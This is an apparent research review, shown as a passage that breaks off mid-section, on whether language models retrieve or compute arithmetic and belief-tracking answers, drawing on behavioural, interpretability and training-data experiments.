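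A slow decline in accuracy can also be misread. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in other bases as they moved from two-digit to four-digit sums. They took this as a sign of memorization, because extra digits should not make a stored answer harder to recall. But there are 81 million sums of two four-digit numbers, far too many for most of them to appear in text. Accuracy would also fall slowly if the model used a more reliable procedure in base 10. A model that gets each digit right 99% of the time would fall from 98% accuracy on two digits to 96% on four, while one that gets each digit right 80% of the time would fall from 64% to 41%.

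#### Trying the same problem again

Giving a model the same problem several times can help distinguish slips from missing answers. Suppose a model gets 8% of problems right on the first try. If it has stored those answers and cannot compute the rest, more tries should add little beyond lucky guesses. If it instead has an 8% chance of completing the steps correctly on every problem, it should solve about 93% of the problems at least once in 32 independent tries (1 − 0.92³²).

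Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave eight reasoning models 32 tries at each problem in a set of sums and products in bases 7 and 10. On three-digit sums in base 7, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 8% of the problems on its first try and 98% within 32 tries. This is consistent with the model following a procedure but often making mistakes. Guessing is unlikely to explain the result, because nearly 600 different answers are possible.

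The same model never solved a base-7 multiplication problem with seven or more digits. This doesn't show that it retrieved the answers to easier problems, because even a model that computes its answers can fail almost every time when a calculation has enough steps. Each attempt was also limited to 10,240 tokens, which long multiplications could have used up.

### Too many answers to store

We can sometimes rule out retrieval by comparing the storage the answers would need with what the network can hold. There are 10 billion sums of two numbers with up to five digits. The answers range from 0 to 199,998, so storing each one separately takes about 17.6 bits. The whole list needs 176 billion bits, or half that if a + b and b + a share an entry. Song and Ye's small transformers could store about 0.785 bits per parameter. At that rate, a network with 10 million parameters holds about 8 million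 bits, less than one ten-thousandth of what even the shorter list needs. If such a network gets nearly all of a random sample right, it cannot be retrieving most of the answers.

The argument rules out a complete list of answers but not a smaller set of tables. Column addition needs only 200 entries, one for each pair of digits with and without a carried 1. A model might also use one table for a sum's last digit and another for its approximate size. For 24 + 18, the first would give 2 and the second "about 40", which together make 42. Each table stores facts, but the model combines them through intermediate values, so the whole process is computation.

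Tests of large models need longer problems, because at the same storage rate a network with a trillion parameters could hold all 10 billion sums of two five-digit numbers. There are 10²⁰ sums of two ten-digit numbers, too many for any network to store or any training text to contain.

A model also cannot retrieve an answer that nobody has written down. In 2026, AI models solved several open problems in mathematics. The models could not have retrieved the complete proofs, but they may have retrieved parts of them, such as known theorems and standard techniques.

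### The same dispute about people

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether adults retrieve or compute the answers to problems like 3 + 4. People take longer to solve problems with larger numbers, and *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic* describes an early study of this effect by Groen and Parkman. First graders took about 410 milliseconds longer for each extra unit in the smaller number, as if they started from the larger number and counted up. Adults took only about 20 milliseconds longer per unit. That seemed too fast for counting, so Groen and Parkman proposed that adults retrieve the answers.

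If so, practice could explain why larger problems still take adults longer. *The neural bases of the multiplication problem-size effect across countries* describes the view that schoolchildren meet large problems less often and link them to several possible answers. For example, they may link 8 × 6 to 56 as well as 48. But small problems are also quicker to solve by counting, so response times that rise with problem size fit both retrieval and counting.

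*On the problem-size effect in small additions* reports how long 91 adults took to add numbers from 1 to 4, sums that most psychologists thought adults simply remember. Response times rose steadily with the size of each number. The study argues that this fits a fast procedure that moves along a number line or a memorized sequence of numbers. *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving* (Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet, 2016) argues that people mistake this automatic counting for retrieval.

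Chen and Campbell reviewed the evidence in 2018 and found no reason to give up the retrieval theory. Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory*, replied that Chen and Campbell had reached some of their conclusions by leaving out relevant problems. *Early Engagement of Parietal Cortex for Subtraction Solving Predicts Longitudinal Gains* (2020) reports that researchers had still not reached a consensus on addition.

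Groen and Parkman's reasoning resembles the inference from a frequency gradient to retrieval in language models. They compared retrieval with children's slow counting, although years of practice might make counting much faster. *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* makes the same point about children, whose silent counting may become a rapid mental scan through frequent practice.

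### Applying the tests to false-belief stories

These tests also work outside arithmetic. In a false-belief story, Maya puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the house. Leo then moves them to a shelf. The model must say where Maya will look first when she comes back. The right answer is the drawer, because she does not know that Leo moved the keys.

Stories like this are common in psychology, so a model could succeed by following a familiar script and naming the first location. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman reported that trivial changes to such stories made a language model fail. The table compares the script's answer with the right answer for some altered stories.

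| Version of the story | Right answer | Answer from the script |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Drawer | Drawer |
| A passport moves from a suitcase to a desk | Suitcase | Suitcase |
| Maya watches Leo through a glass door | Shelf | Drawer |
| The door is glass, but Maya has driven away | Drawer | Drawer |

The passport story is a new combination of words, but the script still gives the right answer, so success there does little to separate reasoning from recall. The third version is more useful because the script gives the wrong answer. If a model answers "drawer", we should also ask whether Maya saw Leo move the keys. If it answers no, it has misunderstood the glass door and may still reason correctly about beliefs. If it answers yes, recall of the script becomes more likely. The last version detects whether a model has merely learned to change its answer whenever a story mentions glass.

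People fail on altered everyday problems too. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave short scenarios to 142 people and 46 language models. In one, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The soup should get colder, but people and models often chose "warmer". People averaged 71%, below DeepSeek-R1 at 90% and GPT-5.2 at 87%. A second group of people tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same question again, so inattention does not explain the mistakes.

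Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching. Whether or not they are right, a model's failure on an altered story is weak evidence that it has memorized the original unless people do much better on the same stories.

Longer stories allow a stronger test. Suppose Leo moves the keys ten times among five places, and Maya sees only some of the moves. She should look where she last knew the keys to be. Each move has four possible destinations, and Maya either sees it or does not, so there are more than a billion possible stories from any starting place. A model that gets nearly all of a random sample right cannot be retrieving the answers. It also cannot be naming the first place every time, because that would usually be wrong. It may still be following a narrow rule, such as naming the last place Maya saw the keys. That would be computation, but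 it might fail on a story in which someone lies to her.

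## Tests inside the model: the dispute over arithmetic

A model's answers can show that it has not stored every answer, but they seldom reveal the procedure that produced them. When a model's parameters are public, researchers can examine that procedure directly. Several groups have done this for arithmetic in large language models, sometimes in the same models, and they disagree about what they found.

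### What internal evidence has to show

To show that a model computes, researchers need to find an intermediate value, such as the carried one in the earlier example of 27 + 15, and show that changing it changes the answer. They need to do both for rare inputs too, because a model might compute some sums and retrieve others.

The standard for retrieval is just as demanding. The model must have a store specific to one sum, such as 36 + 59, and removing that store must make the model fail on that sum but not on similar sums, such as 36 + 58. If the model then does worse on every sum, the removed part is one the model uses for all sums, which could be a procedure.

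The easiest test is to look for intermediate values in the model's activations. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained probes on the activations of Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta with 32 layers. The probes' accuracy at detecting carries in three-digit sums began to rise around layer 14 and was close to 100% by layer 19. The sum itself became readable at about the same depth, but the right answer became the model's top choice only between layers 23 and 31. Yan interprets this sequence as evidence that the model computes the sum rather than recalling a memorized answer. But a probe may detect a carry that the model never uses, so the stronger studies also change the activations.

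### Adding on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models add numbers from 0 to 99. One was GPT-J, the model with the large frequency gaps described at the start. It got 80.5% of the 10,000 sums right.

They found that the models represent a number on several circles at once, much like the small network that learned modular addition, and also along a straight line that follows the number's size. A circle combined with a line makes a helix. The activations for a number *a* are roughly

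helix(*a*) = *C* × [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

where *C* is a matrix fitted to the model's activations and *T* is the number of steps in a full turn. On the circle with ten steps, 36 and 46 are in the same place. The circles give these positions for 36 + 59:

| Steps in a full turn | 36 | 59 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
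| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

Neighbouring numbers on the largest circle are only 3.6° apart. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an article from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, suggests that the smaller circles help separate numbers like 95 and 96.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on sums such as 40 + 59 and replaced the activations for the first number with those for another, such as 36. At the best layer, patching in the real activations raised the score of the new sum's answer, here 95, by 8.34 on average. Patching in the fitted helix, which describes each number with only nine values, raised it by 7.21. Using the nine directions in which the activations varied most raised it by 6.13, and a fitted polynomial raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect.

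GPT-J then appears to add in stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring both helices to the final position. Layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

This is good evidence that GPT-J uses these representations, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. A model that looked up 95 in a table and then represented it on a helix would pass some of the same tests. Their patching experiments also used only sums the model got right, so they show little about why it gets others wrong.

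### Many small rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reaches a different conclusion about some of the same models. It examines individual neurons in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. Neurons are the units in the parts of a layer that process one position at a time. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the activations and, when active, adds a fixed list of numbers to them.

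For each of the four basic operations, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of Llama 3 8B's behaviour on that operation. An automated method matched 91% of the important neurons to a simple rule. For example, one neuron was active for 226 − 68 = 158 because the result was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of answers in that range. Other neurons responded to even numbers, or to results with a particular remainder.

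Rules this crude can still produce an exact answer when combined. Suppose one neuron supports every answer from 150 to 180, another supports every answer from 130 to 160, and a third supports every answer that ends in 8. Only 158 gets support from all three.

Nikankin and colleagues tested the rules by switching off all the neurons that implemented one of them. Accuracy, initially about 95%, fell by an average of 29 percentage points, and it generally fell more on problems the rule applied to than on others. The model did not fail completely, partly because several other rules still supported the right answer.

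They call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that it is neither a robust algorithm nor memorization. It counts as computation under this report's definitions, because each rule covers a class of inputs and produces an intermediate result that helps determine the answer.

Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems the model got right with 50 it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total. This resembles the small margins of rare items in the equation given earlier, but we would need to compare the support for common and rare numbers to know whether training frequency is the reason.

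They also followed Pythia-6.9B through training, from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The rules developed gradually, and at every checkpoint, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero. The frequency gap in multiplication widened over roughly the same period in other Pythia models. So the gap can grow while a model relies on shared rules, although the Pythia-6.9B experiment did not compare common and rare numbers.

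### One neuron, two descriptions

The helix and the bag of heuristics conflict less than their names suggest. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the input to a neuron as a combination of waves. Consider an invented neuron whose input for a sum *s* is

cos(2π(*s* − 5)/10)

and which is active only when this is positive. The input is 1 if the sum ends in 5, 0.81 if it ends in 4 or 6, and 0.31 if it ends in 3 or 7. For every other last digit it is negative. We could call this neuron a rule for sums that end in roughly 5, or a reading from the circle with ten steps. If the wave instead has 100 steps and peaks at 95, the neuron is active for sums from 71 to 119, which makes it a rule about a range.

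Agreement about the circles would not settle which procedure a model uses. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that other researchers found two procedures, nicknamed the Clock and the Pizza, in small networks trained on modular addition, and that both use circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark think large models may combine several methods. The helix for the sum had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

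An intervention can therefore rule out explanations that predict the wrong result, but several may remain. That is often enough to decide between retrieval and computation. The Clock and the Pizza, for example, each apply the same steps to every pair of numbers, so a model that uses either one is computing the answer.

### A table inside the sum 36 + 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024, adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer by treating the problem as "something near 36 plus something near 60", which gives "about 92". The other finds the last digit by looking up 6 and 9 in a table of one-digit sums, which gives 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

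As with the two tables for 24 + 18 described earlier, the lookup is retrieval but the whole path from 36 + 59 to 95 is computation. Whether the model retrieves or computes therefore depends on which part we are describing. The difference shows in what would happen if we removed each kind of store:

| What we remove | What should fail |
|---|---|
| A stored link from 36 + 59 to 95 | That sum, and probably 59 + 36 |
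| The table entry for 6 and 9 | All sums with these last digits, or 200 of the 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99 |
| The estimate of size | Sums in general, often by a multiple of 10 |

The model also uses the table entry for 6 and 9 outside written sums. For example, the entry is active when the model predicts the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When researchers replaced the entry with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected if the model uses the table to find the last digit. A stored answer to the written problem "36 + 59" would not explain this.

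During training, the model would use the table entry whenever it added numbers ending in 6 and 9, so how often 36 and 59 appeared together should have little effect.

When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Researchers found different steps inside it, so a model's own explanation cannot replace these tests.

### Changing one digit

Models seem to handle each digit of an answer separately, not only the last. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found that four models have separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds of a three-digit answer. Three of these models read a number like 347 as a single token, so they had to learn to separate the digits.

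One of their examples uses 347 + 231 = 578 and 261 + 512 = 773. They ran the model on the second sum, saved the activations of the neurons for the units digit, and copied them into a run on the first. The answer became 573, with the units digit of the second sum and the other digits of the first.

But the swap often failed. In Llama 3 8B, swapping the units produced exactly the intended answer for 51% of additions, compared with 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. For one set of subtractions in the larger Llama 3 70B, swapping the tens worked only 7.5% of the time. The groups were also large, and on average about 60% of the neurons in a layer of Llama 3 8B belonged to at least one of them.

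An answer of 573 doesn't prove that the model computed, even though it answers neither problem. The model could have retrieved 578 as a whole and then represented its three digits separately, and the swap would still produce 573. To rule this out, the swap has to change something the model uses before it has the answer, as replacing the last digits 6 and 9 did in Claude.

The main tests also used only sums without carries, in which each column is independent of the others. In the small addition models, researchers changed the deciding carry and the digit changed as expected, which is stronger evidence of a complete procedure.

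### When the model gets the answer wrong

A frequency effect is a pattern of errors, so the most useful internal tests include problems that the model gets wrong. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, for example, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents months on a circle with 12 steps and could have found the answer by moving halfway round.

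Their evidence comes from patching activations at the final position. When they swapped the month before the neurons in layer 18, the answer changed as expected more than 95% of the time. After layer 18, swapping the month no longer worked reliably, but swapping the result worked almost perfectly. The neurons in that layer therefore appear to combine the two inputs. Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 of them, about 0.2% of the neurons in that part of the layer, and the model used the same 28 for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

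They also patched between different kinds of question. Copying the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months often made the model answer "February". Copying from the question about August into an ordinary sum made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. If the model had retrieved "February" as the answer to the August question, we would have no reason to expect 14.

The most revealing cases are questions the model got wrong, such as "what month is twenty months after October?" The right sum is 30, which means June. In 63% of these cases, patching the result into an ordinary addition problem produced the right sum, so the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month. This step may be rare in training, since people seldom need to convert 30 into a month, but the experiment did not measure how often it occurred there.

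Goodfire acknowledges that this account of the mechanism is still incomplete. To change an answer by moving the sum around its circles, the researchers had to make the circles ten times their natural size.

In a follow-up, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) gave the same model month questions with sums up to 96. It got every question right when the sum was 12 or less, but only 36.3% overall. They then trained it to place the month number and the number to be added more precisely on their circles, without showing it the right answers. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, slightly more than the 71.9% from ordinary training on the right answers.

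Blurred circles don't seem to have caused most of the errors. When Todd and colleagues copied just the sharper circles into the original model, accuracy rose only one point, to 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the improvement. So training on the circles must also have improved something else, which the current explanation of the mechanism leaves out.

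#### The same problem in another form

A model may fail on a problem in an unfamiliar form because it uses a different mechanism for that form, or because its usual mechanism works less well on it. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) compared these explanations in three Llama 3 models, using the same problems written in symbols, as short stories and as Python code.

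The models used the same core neurons for all three forms. The overlap was greatest among the 50 to 100 most important neurons in each layer, and these followed the same kinds of rules in every form. Naganna and colleagues then found problems that a model solved in one form but not in another, and copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction.

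They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. The result counts against the idea that a model stores its answers separately for each form. But the copied activations came from layer 16 onwards, where a probe can already read the answer, so copying them may have supplied the finished answer instead of repairing the calculation. To locate the fault, researchers would need to copy only the numbers or an early intermediate value.

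### Removing the weights tied to memorization

So far the evidence favours computation, though the procedures are messy and researchers only partly understand them. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) present the strongest evidence for retrieval in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. When they removed parts of a model that it uses to recite memorized text, its arithmetic declined much more than its logical reasoning.

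#### How the method works

Loss curvature measures how sharply a model's loss rises when we change its weights slightly in some direction. Changing the weights that store a memorized passage sharply raises the loss on that passage but hardly affects other text, so the average curvature for those weights over a large sample is low. Weights that help with all kinds of text have higher average curvature.

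As an example with invented numbers, suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 on each of 1,000 passages, so its average is 1. Another has a curvature of 100 on a single memorized passage and zero on the rest, so its average is only 0.1. If we remove the directions with the lowest averages, the model will lose the memorized passage first.

A large model has too many weights to measure every curvature exactly. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation that pairs each direction *j* in a layer's input with a direction *i* in its output:

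curvature of the pair ≈ *λᵢ* × *μⱼ*

*μⱼ* measures how strong the input is in direction *j*, and *λᵢ* measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in the output in direction *i*. They estimated both from about 20 million tokens of text. In three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, they kept the highest-curvature pairs that together made up 60% of the total curvature and removed the rest.

#### What the edit damaged

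For comparison, they used BalancedSubnet, a method that learns to switch off the weights behind a given list of memorized passages. The table shows accuracy in percent, which for the first two rows is the share of passages the model recited exactly.

| Task | Original model | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized training passages | 99.9 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Memorized historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 60.0 |
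| Trivia from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| Science questions with the key fact supplied | 88.8 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| True-or-false logic expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |

In the main comparison, the curvature edit left logical reasoning at 95% to 106% of its original level, recall of facts at 74% to 86%, and mathematics at 66% to 74%. In one school math problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning steps as the original model but then gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260.

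This is a real problem for the view that arithmetic works like logical reasoning. But it does not meet the standard for retrieval, because the edit removed many directions at once and damaged arithmetic in general. Nobody has identified a store for one sum and shown that removing it leaves similar sums intact.

#### Another reading of the damage

Low average curvature can also mean that a model rarely uses a direction. Suppose, in the invented example, that 5 of the 1,000 passages contain a sum, and that a general adding circuit has a curvature of 10 on those passages and zero on the rest. Its average is 0.05, below the memorized passage's 0.1, so the edit would remove the adding circuit first, even though it works for every sum. The method may therefore misclassify a specialized procedure as memorization because sums are uncommon in ordinary text.

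Arithmetic also needs more precision than many other tasks. A small disturbance can turn 95 into 96, while a true-or-false question has only two possible answers. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that the directions they removed could belong to "precise and sophisticated structure", such as the helix.

The comparison with BalancedSubnet somewhat supports this reading. That method removed nearly all the memorized training passages but only a little of the arithmetic, so the two do not depend entirely on the same weights. But it left 60% of the historical quotations intact, so it removed less memorized material overall. It also often made the model produce nonsense in place of a memorized passage, so it may have blocked those passages without erasing them.

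The curvature edit also affected rare facts more than common ones. Accuracy on companies and their chief executives fell by 78% of its original level, while accuracy on countries and their largest cities barely changed. A poorly practised part of a procedure should also be easier to break, so finding that rare sums are more fragile would not show that the model retrieves them.

Two further experiments would be more informative. The first would measure curvature on text containing only sums. Weights that all sums share should then have high average curvature, while weights that store individual answers should still have low average curvature. The second would add a positive control, like the memorized rule in the copying study. Researchers could train a model on invented "sums" with random answers, which it could only memorize, and compare the edit's effect on these with its effect on real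 addition.

### A direction for reasoning

Other researchers have looked for a general difference between reasoning and recall. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, gave four families of models two sets of questions. One set required reasoning, such as (5 + 2) × 3, and the other required memory, such as the capital of the United States. At each layer, they subtracted one average from the other:

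direction = average activations on reasoning questions − average activations on memory questions

This direction separated the two kinds of question across subjects and in English and Chinese. Hong and colleagues also had GPT-4o score exam questions by how much reasoning they required. These scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the position of Llama 3 8B's activations along the direction. Programming questions, which probably require both reasoning and memory, fell near the middle. Moving the activations towards the reasoning side improved performance on reasoning questions, and moving them the other way improved performance on memory questions.

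The intervention shows that the direction influences the answers, but not that the model reasons whenever its activations lie on the reasoning side. The researchers sorted the questions by the method each question seemed to require, not by the method the model used. A model could represent 24 × 18 as a mathematics problem and still retrieve 432.

This matters most for arithmetic, because the two studies place it on opposite sides. Hong and colleagues counted GSM8K as reasoning from the start, while Merullo and colleagues found that removing low-curvature weights hurt performance on the same problems more than on trivia. Both results can be correct, because a model can represent a calculation as a reasoning problem and also depend on specialized weights that it doesn't use for most text. Neither fact shows whether the model stored the answer.

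### Tracking what a character believes

Researchers can run the same internal tests outside arithmetic, for example on stories about characters' beliefs. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), Prakash and colleagues studied a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds.

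The model labels the characters, containers and drinks by their order in the story. At the word "beer", its activations hold the labels for the first character and the first container. When asked what Bob believes is in the bottle, the model uses these two labels to find the matching drink, then looks back a second time to retrieve the word "beer". Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback. If the story says that Carla can see what Bob does, the model creates another label that lets it add Bob's actions to Carla's beliefs.

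Patching the labels changed the answers as this procedure predicts. This is good evidence of computation, because a label such as "first drink" has meaning only within the story, the same steps work whether the drink is beer or coffee, and a stored script about beliefs would not need such labels.

The procedure retrieves words from the prompt, much as an induction head does, rather than from a link stored in training. It could still work better with common words. If a model did worse on stories with unusual names and drinks, the next step would be to patch the labels in those stories. If the answers still changed as predicted, the model would be using the same procedure for rare words, and its errors would probably come from reading or writing those words poorly.

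## Tests through the training data: tracing, removing and planting answers

A stored answer has to come from the training data. If a model retrieves the answer to 24 × 18, a model trained without that problem should fail on it, but if the model computes the answer, leaving the problem out should make little difference.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned this comparison into a definition of memorization:

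memorization score = P(correct | example in the training set) − P(correct | example removed)

Training has random elements, such as the starting parameters, so each probability is the share of training runs that produce a model that answers correctly. Feldman treats an answer as memorized when its score is above a fixed level, such as 0.5.

Suppose that models trained with the example "24 times 18 is 432" answer that problem correctly 95% of the time, and models trained without it do so 5% of the time. The score is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, which suggests retrieval. For "23 times 18 is 414", models trained with the example are right 95% of the time and models trained without it 93%. The score is 0.02, which suggests that the models compute the answer with a procedure that barely depends on that example. Both problems could be equally frequent, and a model trained on both examples would get each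 right 95% of the time, so we couldn't distinguish the two cases by frequency or accuracy.

Near copies can hide retrieval from this test. If the training text contains "24 times 18 is 432" a thousand times, removing one copy leaves 999, and the score will be close to zero even if the model has stored the answer. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) saw this in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, which applied Feldman's definition to whole documents. For each of three collections of text, they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of the documents. They could then score every document by comparing the roughly 100 models that had seen it with the roughly 300 that had not. An unusual report printed in capitals scored 0.65. Two stock-market notices that followed the same template scored less than 0.04, although the models had probably memorized the template.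 To test for retrieval, researchers have to remove every copy, including variants such as "18 times 24".

A score can also be low because the models fail even when they have seen the example. A low score suggests computation only when accuracy is high both with and without the example in the training data.

A high score needs a further check, because a model can use what it learned from one example on other inputs. Feldman considers rare subgroups within a class, such as one species of bird photographed from an unusual angle. If the training set has only one such photograph, removing it may lower accuracy on all similar birds. Similarly, the networks described earlier could add a handwritten character in new combinations after seeing it once. If removing 24 × 18 from the training data also makes the model worse at 24 × 19, the example taught it more than one answer.

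Under this definition, memorization matters most for rare examples, because a model can often predict a common example from others like it. Feldman calculates that with 50,000 samples from a typical uneven distribution, about 17% would appear only once. A learner that failed to fit the data well would lose about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

### Removing a fact completely

Experiments that retrained BERT with set verb frequencies or balanced the carries in addition problems also changed the training data, but they varied how often a model trained on a word or a step. Removing one particular answer from the data is surprisingly difficult.

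In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on Wikipedia, and it learned 20.5% of 3,221 facts, or about 660. They then removed every sentence that mentioned both halves of a learned fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. If one half was fairly rare, they removed every sentence that mentioned it. A new model trained on the remaining text failed on 261 of the learned facts but still got about 60% of them right.

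No rule produces the capital of Poland, so the answers that the model still got right after the removal are not evidence of computation. The search may have missed sentences that used other names, and since the test was multiple choice, the model may have favoured the right answer for other reasons. Removal also led the new model to get some other facts right that the first had got wrong, perhaps because removing "Warsaw" took away a competitor to "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic.

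*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) had the same difficulty with facts in Persian. After the researchers removed the sentences that contained both halves of a fact, the model still predicted many of the facts correctly. Recall dropped when they removed every mention of the subject. They also removed random text as a control and concluded that the missing evidence caused the drop, not having less text.

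Researchers can save time by repeating only part of the training. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) start from a saved checkpoint, edit the training text that follows, and retrain on that stretch alone. Their experiments support a causal link between a fact's parts appearing together in the training text and the model learning that fact, but the documents they identified did not fully explain the models' factual knowledge. The model also keeps anything it learned before the checkpoint.

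Even limited retraining takes a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar, needed about 5,700 hours of processor time to check its results this way.

### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions are a cheaper substitute. They estimate how much a model's score for an answer would change if one training document were missing. In simplified form,

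influence = **g**(answer) · *H*⁻¹ **g**(document)

Here **g**(document) and **g**(answer) are the gradients of the loss on the document and on the answer, and *H* describes the curvature of the training loss. A positive influence means that training on the document makes the answer more likely.

Consider an invented model with two parameters, where the document's gradient is (2, 1) and the answer's is (3, −1). If both parameters have a curvature of 1, the influence is 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5, so the document helps. If the first parameter's curvature is 10 instead, the influence is 6/10 − 1 = −0.4, so the document slightly hurts. The estimate therefore depends on accurate curvature values, which researchers can only approximate for a large model. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) developed an approximation that works for models with up to 52 billion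 parameters.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this approximation to compare facts with reasoning. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical questions, which asked for two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line, or the solution of a linear equation. Ruis and colleagues then ranked 5 million documents from the training text by their influence on each response.

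They searched the 500 most influential documents for each question to see whether any contained the answer:

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

The 5 million documents contained the answers to many reasoning steps. For 13 of the 20 two-step sums, a search of part of the collection found answers to individual steps in documents outside the top 500.

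The documents that did rank highly often showed a method. For the slope questions, explanations or code for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of 20 questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even when the numbers differed, while factual questions mostly depended on different documents from one another. We would expect this pattern if the frequency of a kind of task matters more than the frequency of a particular problem.

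Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models' approach to these problems is unlike retrieval. The shared influence is better evidence for this than the missing answers, because influence functions, like Feldman's score, can miss the effect of duplicated content. A step such as 7 − 4 = 3 probably appears in so many documents that no single one has much influence, even if the model has stored the result. The scores also covered the whole written response, so a document could rank highly because the model learned from it how to set out its steps. Ruis and colleagues found that the format explained some of the shared influence, but they mostly found no shared influence for control questions that looked similar and needed no reasoning.

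The researchers searched only a sample of the training text, so a rare document outside it could have supplied an answer, though they think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic. The analysis also left out the attention heads and the later training that taught the models to follow instructions.

#### How far to trust the rankings

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blame errors in the approximation, uncertainty about whether training had converged, and the fact that a change in a model's parameters need not change its behaviour. Ruis and colleagues had checked their own version of the method by removing influential examples from the data used to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number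 of examples at random.

*DATE-LM* (2025) is more favourable to tracing methods. In earlier tests, a simple text search often found the documents behind a fact better than these methods did, because the documents shared words with the question. *DATE-LM* removed this advantage by using consistently corrupted answers, and the tracing methods then did better than text search.

Sindlinger and colleagues used their retrained models to check influence functions directly. For facts that the model had lost when they removed the relevant sentences, they looked at the ten sentences each method ranked highest. At best, 26% of these sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, or 35% in a second model trained on other text. With one method, 66% of the top sentences in the Wikipedia model mentioned only one half, such as Paris without France.

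These models were much smaller than Command R, but the result suggests that a stored answer can easily be missing from a list of influential documents. On their own, the table's low figures for reasoning are therefore weak evidence against retrieval. The contrast with the figures for facts is more convincing, since Ruis and colleagues used the same method for both.

### Planting wrong answers

Researchers can avoid searching for copies by planting an answer instead of removing one. If the planted answer is wrong, no rule will produce it, and a model that reliably gives it must have stored it.

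*Reason to Rote*, which found that memorized errors depend on a working procedure, planted wrong answers in the training data for two tasks. In the first, small transformers learned from 40,000 four-digit sums. In the main experiment, 5% of the answers were random numbers with every digit wrong, so 3012 + 2473 might be given as 7143 instead of 5485.

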